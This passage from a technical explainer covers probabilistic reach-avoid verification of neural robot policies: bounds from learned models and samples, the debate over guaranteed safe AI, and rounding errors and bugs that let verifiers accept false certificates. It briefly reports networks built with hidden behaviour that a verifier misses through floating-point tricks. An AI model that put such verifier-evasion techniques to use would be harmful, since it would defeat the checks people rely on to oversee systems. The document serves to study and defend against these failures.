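For a neural policy, the same technique would add a dimension for each unknown parameter, and the number of cells would grow as it does with any added dimension. The technique also covers only parameters that stay constant during a run, so friction that changes as the floor dries would need a different model. The strategy in the proof may also depend on the parameter, and a robot can follow such a strategy only if it has access to the parameter's value.

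### Bounds from learned models

When a system's equations are unknown, a neural network can learn them from recorded steps. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) use a network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, so its predictions reflect the uncertainty left in the weights after training. They divide the states into cells and work backwards from the last time step to find a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely in time.

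The paper states that the bound is valid only for the weight distribution that training produced, which is itself an approximation. The model also draws new weights at every step. This treats uncertainty about the system as new random noise each time, although a robot with a misjudged wheel has the same wheel throughout the run. Independent errors of size e typically add up to about 10e over 100 steps, because many cancel, while a constant error adds up to 100e. The model can therefore make long runs look safer than they are.

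Other methods skip the equations and learn the success probability itself. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define a function W that equals −M in the target and M in the unsafe set, for some fixed number M. Elsewhere it satisfies

W(x) = max{−M, min{g(x), γ·E[W(x′)]}},

where g is positive outside the target and γ is a discount factor below 1. They proved that when W(x) is negative, the reach-avoid probability from x is at least −W(x)/M.

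Discounting weakens this bound on long runs. A policy that always reaches the target after exactly 100 steps gets a bound of γ¹⁰⁰, which is only 0.37 when γ is 0.99. A bound of 0.999999 would require γ to be at least 1 − 10⁻⁸. At that γ, a learned function that misses the equation by r can be wrong by as much as r/(1 − γ), or 100 million times r. Keeping the error in the probability below one in a million would require r below 10⁻¹⁴·M.

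In their practical algorithm, Pan and colleagues correct for the problem of long runs by dividing by an estimate of the discounting effect. The correction relies on an approximation, so the result is no longer a guaranteed bound.

### Guarantees from samples alone

Two statistical methods give guarantees without any model of the noise. One is the scenario approach, in which a designer collects random samples, called scenarios, and chooses a design that works for all of them. Suppose a robot will carry out a fixed plan of five moves with two coordinates each, so the designer chooses ten numbers. Each scenario is one recorded sequence of disturbances. If the requirements are convex in the ten numbers, meaning that any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable, a plan that works for all the scenarios will probably also work for new disturbances.

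Campi and Garatti proved a precise version of this in 2008. With N scenarios and d decision variables, the probability that the chosen design fails on more than a fraction p₀ of new scenarios is at most

Σ C(N, i) · p₀^i · (1 − p₀)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1.

This is the same sum as in the Clopper-Pearson interval, so each extra decision variable costs as much as tolerating one more failure in a test. With d = 1, it becomes the zero-failure rule. A simpler sufficient number of scenarios is

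N = (2/p₀)·(ln(1/β) + d),

where 1 − β is the confidence level. For p₀ = 10⁻⁶, β = 10⁻⁶ and ten variables, the simpler formula gives about 48 million scenarios and the exact sum about 33 million.

The method doesn't suit neural certificates. Each certificate network on the square floor has about 33,500 parameters, so the simpler formula would require 67 billion scenarios. Even with that many scenarios, the theorem wouldn't apply, because the conditions on a network aren't convex in its weights.

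Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, can measure a model's error. The tester makes n calibration runs with the real robot and records a score for each, such as the largest distance between the robot's real and predicted positions. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1). A planner can then keep the robot at least the largest recorded distance from every obstacle.

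For a probability of one in a million, this takes 999,999 calibration runs, a third of what the zero-failure rule requires at 95% confidence. Fewer runs are enough because the guarantee is weaker. The one-in-a-million figure is an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have collected. For about 37% of these sets, new runs exceed the recorded maximum more often than once in a million. A tester who wants 95% confidence in the set actually collected still needs 3 million runs.

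Both methods require future runs to resemble the recorded ones. If the distribution of whole runs changes by a total variation distance D, the probability of exceeding the limit can rise by as much as D. If the robot moves to a building where one run in 10,000 meets a new kind of obstacle, that probability could be about a hundred times the one-in-a-million figure.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

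Researchers disagree about whether proofs about models can also assure much more general AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes basing the safety of high-stakes AI on a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. A reach-avoid proof for a neural policy has the same structure on a small scale. Safeguarded AI, a British government programme that pursues the proposal, funded part of the research by Neustroev and colleagues.

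In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof establishes facts about symbols and not about the physical world. The most concerning threats, such as an engineered pathogen, involve human bodies and societies, and nobody can model these in enough detail or measure their starting conditions precisely enough. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about software in 1993.

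Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She emphasises that the guarantees are meant to be relative to a world model and don't promise certainty about the world itself. A model can also account for uncertainty by allowing a range of possible behaviours, much as a parametric certificate covers a range of friction values.

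The two sides therefore agree more about what a proof can establish than about whether good enough models are possible. The square floor partly supports each side. A certificate with moderate slack keeps its full bound when noise densities are 10% too low throughout, so a model doesn't have to be exact. But the same certificate doesn't cover events the model leaves out, and they must occur in no more than about one step in 100 million for a one-in-a-million threshold to be met.

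For a robot in a fenced area, engineers can list most of what might happen and physically limit the rest. A language model that writes software or advises people has no comparable boundary. Its "state" would have to include the computers and people it affects, and there is no agreed way to define which of those states are unsafe. The case for guarantees is much stronger when the AI system controls something narrow, such as a machine or a power grid, and its actions pass through a checker before they take effect.

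Monitoring during operation can also help. If a robot detects noise outside the assumed range, it can switch to a simple backup controller that brings it to a stop. This helps with unmodelled events that leave enough time to react, provided the backup works under the new conditions. It doesn't help when a single bad step can cause failure, or when the sensors can't detect the model's error.

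## Rounding errors, software bugs and checks by simulation

The theorem behind a certificate is about real numbers, but the verifier is a program that computes with a limited number of digits. Rounding errors and software bugs can both make the program accept a certificate that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The bound may then not hold, even if the equations describe the robot perfectly.

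### Storing the threshold

Rounding can matter as soon as a program stores the threshold ρ. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, the numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) apart. The closest one to 0.999999 is 1 − 17 × 2⁻²⁴, so a program that stores ρ in this format and then calculates 1 − ρ gets 1.013 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶. The relative error grows quickly at higher thresholds.

| Threshold ρ | 1 − ρ after 32-bit storage | Error |
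|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 1.0002 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.02% |
| 0.999999 | 1.013 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3% |
| 0.9999999 | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| 0.99999999 | 0 | no finite level |

If the verifier converts ρ = 0.999999 to a 32-bit number before subtracting it from 1, it would require the logarithmic certificate to reach only 13.802 in the unsafe set instead of 13.816. An accepted certificate would then prove a failure probability of at most 1.013 in a million, slightly above the claimed 1 in a million. Storing the failure probability instead of the threshold avoids the problem, because 32-bit numbers are much closer together near 10⁻⁶ than near 1. Doing the subtraction with a 64-bit ρ, the default precision in Python, also avoids it.

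### Errors in the network bounds

Rounding can give the result of each 32-bit operation a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. A neuron in the certificate's second or third hidden layer adds up 128 products and a constant, so its error can reach about 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the terms' absolute values. If large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, that sum can be far bigger than the result. If the absolute values add up to 1,000, the neuron's output could be wrong by about 0.008, and later layers can enlarge the error.

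Some graphics cards also offer a faster format, TensorFloat-32, which rounds the inputs to a matrix multiplication to about three significant digits. The same neuron's value could then be off by about 1. JAX, the Python library that Badings and colleagues used, selects this format by default on cards that support it, including theirs.

Suppose every value the verifier computes for V, and for the logarithm of the average after one step, is within e of the true value. V could then be as high as e at an initial state and e too low at an unsafe one, which would multiply the proven failure probability by up to exp(2e), an increase of only 2% for e = 0.01. Errors matter more for the third condition, because V could actually rise by up to 2e at a step where the verifier calculated a fall. Over 100 steps with this e, these rises could increase the bound to about 7.5 in a million, and the certificate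 would no longer prove that the robot ever arrives. If e is known, the verifier can prevent this by requiring V to fall by an extra 2e in every cell.

### Sums and exponentials

Averaging over the noise means summing at most 576 terms on the square floor. All of them are positive, so nothing cancels, and rounding in 32-bit summation changes the logarithm of the total by at most about 0.00003.

The exponentials can overflow. The four certificates that Badings and colleagues plot take values between −20 and 75, and the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about e^88.7. But the verifier uses upper bounds on V, which may be well above the exact values. If a bound exceeds 88.7, its exponential becomes infinite. An infinite average should make the cell fail, which is safe. But multiplying infinity by zero gives "not a number", and every greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is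 false. A program that looks for cells whose average is too high would therefore miss such a cell and accept it.

The log-sum-exp form prevents the overflow. If the noise cells have probabilities pᵢ and upper limits vᵢ, and m is the largest of these limits, then

ln Σ pᵢ·exp(vᵢ) = m + ln Σ pᵢ·exp(vᵢ − m).

The exponents on the right are all zero or negative. Very small terms may round to zero, which lowers the sum slightly, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee an upper bound. Badings and colleagues remark that any RASM can be capped at 1/(1−ρ), which is a million when ρ = 0.999999. This gives another remedy: the verifier could replace every vᵢ above 13.8 with 13.8, so that no exponential exceeds a million.

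### Rounding in the safe direction

Interval arithmetic with outward rounding accounts for all of these errors. The program rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up, so the true value stays between them. For example, 1.26 × 1.13 = 1.4238. Rounding this to the nearest three-digit number gives 1.42, which is too low for an upper limit, while outward rounding gives 1.43. The interval bound propagation described earlier is sound in exact arithmetic without this step, but a program that rounds to the nearest number can return intervals that are slightly too narrow.

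Processors can be set to round up or down, but the fast matrix routines for graphics cards generally don't offer this option. A verifier can instead compute as usual and widen each result by a proven error bound, such as the one for the 128 products above. Using 64-bit numbers makes that bound about 500 million times smaller, but the graphics card in the experiments runs 64-bit arithmetic at 1/64 of its 32-bit speed, so a 20-second check could take up to about 20 minutes. That would be acceptable for a final check after a faster search.

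Badings and colleagues prove their theorems for real numbers and don't state which precision or rounding mode their verifier uses. The description of their public software package, *Experiments for 'Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates'* (2025), doesn't include these details either. JAX uses 32-bit numbers by default, so 32-bit arithmetic is more likely. Neither the paper nor the package description establishes that the reported proofs account for rounding. The proofs may still be correct, since most cells may pass by margins much larger than the rounding errors.

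The controller on the robot rounds too. If it sends each coordinate of the action as one of 256 evenly spaced values, each can differ from the network's exact output by up to 0.0039. With the average certificate constant on the square floor, this requires slack of about 0.10, a tenth of the decrease in the earlier example of a cell where V falls by 1.

### Leaving the modelled region

The proof also needs a rule for states outside the region that the cells cover. Badings and colleagues define the next state as always lying inside the region, but their printed equations don't ensure this. For example, a full-strength action can bring the pendulum's angular velocity to 5, although the region ends at 0.7. The paper gives no rule for such cases.

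A false certificate for the square floor shows why this matters. Let x₁ be the robot's horizontal position, and suppose the policy pushes the robot sideways, away from the centre, at full strength wherever |x₁| is above 0.3. Take

V(x) = 24·(0.89 − |x₁|).

At the initial states |x₁| is at least 0.9, so V is below zero. In the unsafe areas |x₁| is at most 0.3, so V is at least 14.2. Wherever V is below 13.8, each step lowers it by about 4.7 after allowing for the noise. All three conditions hold on the whole floor at a threshold of 0.999999, and the cells would pass the check at a mesh size of 0.01. But the robot drives off the floor in its first step and never reaches the target.

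A verifier would accept this certificate if it evaluated V beyond the edge. Treating everything beyond the edge as unsafe would prevent this mistake. Adding walls to the equations would also prevent it, because a robot pressed against a wall can no longer lower V. Policies trained to approach the centre are unlikely to behave this way, but the proof shouldn't rely on that.

Mistakes in the specification can have a similar effect. In the paper's appendix, one of the drone's unsafe boxes has an interval from 0.4 to 0.3. This is probably a misprint, but if the program contained the same interval, that box would be empty and the verifier would have nothing to check there.

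### Verifiers that gave wrong answers

In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors can invalidate the results of neural network verifiers. They studied image classifiers, for which a verifier tries to prove that no small change to an image alters the network's answer. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier only just accepted them, then searched for small changes that did alter the answer, and found some for images that the verifier had declared safe. Other researchers built networks with hidden behaviour that a verifier missed because of rounding. A network can do this by adding a huge number and subtracting it again, because in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 gives 0 instead of 1.

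These attacks were deliberate, and nobody designs a certificate network to exploit its verifier's errors. But the learner-verifier loop proposes candidates until the verifier accepts one, so each round gives a faulty verifier another chance to accept a false candidate. If the chance of this were one in a thousand per round, the probability of it happening within a hundred rounds would be about 10%.

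The yearly competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, catches some errors by comparing tools. If one tool reports that a property holds and another produces an input that violates it, the organisers can run the input through the network and penalise the first tool. This check misses a false result if no tool finds a violation. SoundnessBench, a more recent set of test problems, addresses this with networks trained to contain violations that are hard to find, and it has revealed bugs in established verifiers. A similar test for reach-avoid verifiers could include false certificates such as the one for the robot that drives off the floor.

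### Checking the proof separately

A verifier can also record its reasoning so that a smaller program can check it. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, does this for claims that no violation exists. It splits the problem into cases until each contains only linear constraints, then uses Farkas' lemma, by which any set of linear inequalities without a solution can be combined into an obvious contradiction. For example, the constraints x ≥ 2.5, y ≥ x + 1 and y ≤ 3 add up to 0 ≥ 0.5. Finding the right combination may take a long search, but checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

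The first checker for these proofs had no formal guarantee that its code was correct. Researchers have since implemented a checker in Imandra, an interactive theorem prover, which lets them prove properties of the checker itself. Users then have less software to trust, although they still have to trust the theorem prover and the statement of the property.

A verifier can also bound the rounding errors in its own arithmetic. According to its developers, who describe it as unfinished research code, alabsystems' *ny* attaches certified rounding-error bounds to every calculation that affects its answer and runs each counterexample through the network before reporting it. Such a tool could check the first two conditions of a logRASM, but the third would need extra work.

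A second program can check a finished logRASM without repeating the training or the search, because the proof consists of two networks and a list of cells. If a proof on the square floor ended with a million cells, checking each against 576 noise cells would take about 4 × 10¹³ multiplications, or about 11 hours on one processor core doing a billion per second. Someone else should write this program from the published definitions, since copied code could contain the same bugs.

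### What artifact evaluation covers

Many computer science conferences invite authors to submit their software for artifact evaluation, in which volunteers install it and try to reproduce the paper's main results. The package *Experiments for 'Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates'* accompanies the CAV 2025 version of the paper (CAV is a conference on computer-aided verification). It links to the source code and includes the software in two ready-to-run containers for different processor types. Only one of the containers can use a graphics card.

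Such a package lets others confirm that the program runs and gives results like the reported ones, but any bugs in the program will affect their results too. Artifact reviewers have limited time and don't normally check whether the code implements the theorem correctly or rounds in the safe direction. For soundness, the main benefit of making the code public is that someone else can check this later.

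### Refuting a faulty proof by simulation

Simulation can expose a seriously wrong proof in far fewer runs than it takes to confirm a correct one. If a policy's failure probability is at most one in a million, the chances of seeing failures in 100,000 runs have the following upper limits.

| Failures in 100,000 runs | Chance if the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 9.5% |
| 2 or more | 0.47% |
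| 3 or more | 0.015% |

Three or more failures in 100,000 simulated runs would be strong evidence against a proof of 99.9999% reach-avoid probability, since a true claim would produce them in only about 1.5 out of 10,000 such tests. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs on average would fail at least three times with 99.7% probability. One that fails once in 100,000 runs would do so with only 8% probability, so the test detects large errors but usually misses moderate ones. If no run fails, the zero-failure rule shows only that the failure probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁵, at 95% confidence.

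Because the claim covers every initial state, the tester can choose the starting positions that look most dangerous and change them in response to earlier runs, as long as the noise stays random. A tester trying to refute the claim, unlike one trying to confirm it, should not count unfinished runs as failures.

The certificate also implies bounds that are easier to test. For example, the failure probability from a state where V is 9.2 should be at most 1%. If 25 or more of 1,000 runs from that state fail, something is almost certainly wrong, because this would happen in fewer than one in 20,000 such tests if the certificate were valid.

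Some checks don't require complete runs. The tester can calculate V in 64-bit arithmetic at a million random states and compare each value with the verifier's stored limits for the cell containing that state. A value clearly outside those limits reveals an error in the bounds. The tester can do the same for the average over the noise. All of these tests should use separately written equations, because a simulator that shares the verifier's code would repeat mistakes such as a wrong sign in the equations of motion.

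Badings and colleagues report no simulated runs of their verified policies. On the square floor, 100,000 runs would take a graphics card well under a second, and one run would be enough to reveal the robot that drives off the floor.

### The chance that the proof is wrong

Littlewood and Strigini's objection that a proof can contain errors can be put into numbers. Let q be the probability that the proof is faulty, and r the policy's failure probability in that case. The overall failure probability is then at most

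(1 − q) × 10⁻⁶ + q·r.

If q, the chance that the proof is faulty, is 1 in 1,000, and a policy with a faulty proof fails once in 100 runs, the second term is 10⁻⁵, ten times the certified failure probability. At the same failure rate, q would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to keep the second term below one in a million. Nobody has measured q for a verifier of this kind, and it has to include the chance of mistakes in the theorem, the code and the specification.

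A modest number of simulated runs reduces this term sharply, because a policy that fails often is unlikely to pass them all. The probability that the proof is faulty, n runs all succeed and the next run fails is q·r(1 − r)^n. This is largest when r is about 1/n, and for 100,000 runs it is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ q. Dividing by the probability that all n runs succeed gives the last column of the table.

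| Chance that the proof is faulty | Added failure probability without simulation, if r = 1% | Added failure probability after 100,000 clean runs, for any r |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁴ | at most 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10% | 10⁻³ | at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻³ | at most 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

An assessor who is 99% sure that the proof is correct could claim an overall failure probability of about 1.04 in a million after 100,000 simulated runs without a failure. This figure depends on the assessor's 99% confidence in the proof. It is also an average over starting positions, so the simulated runs must start from the same mix of positions as the real ones. Without the proof, the same runs would only support claiming a failure probability about 30 times higher.
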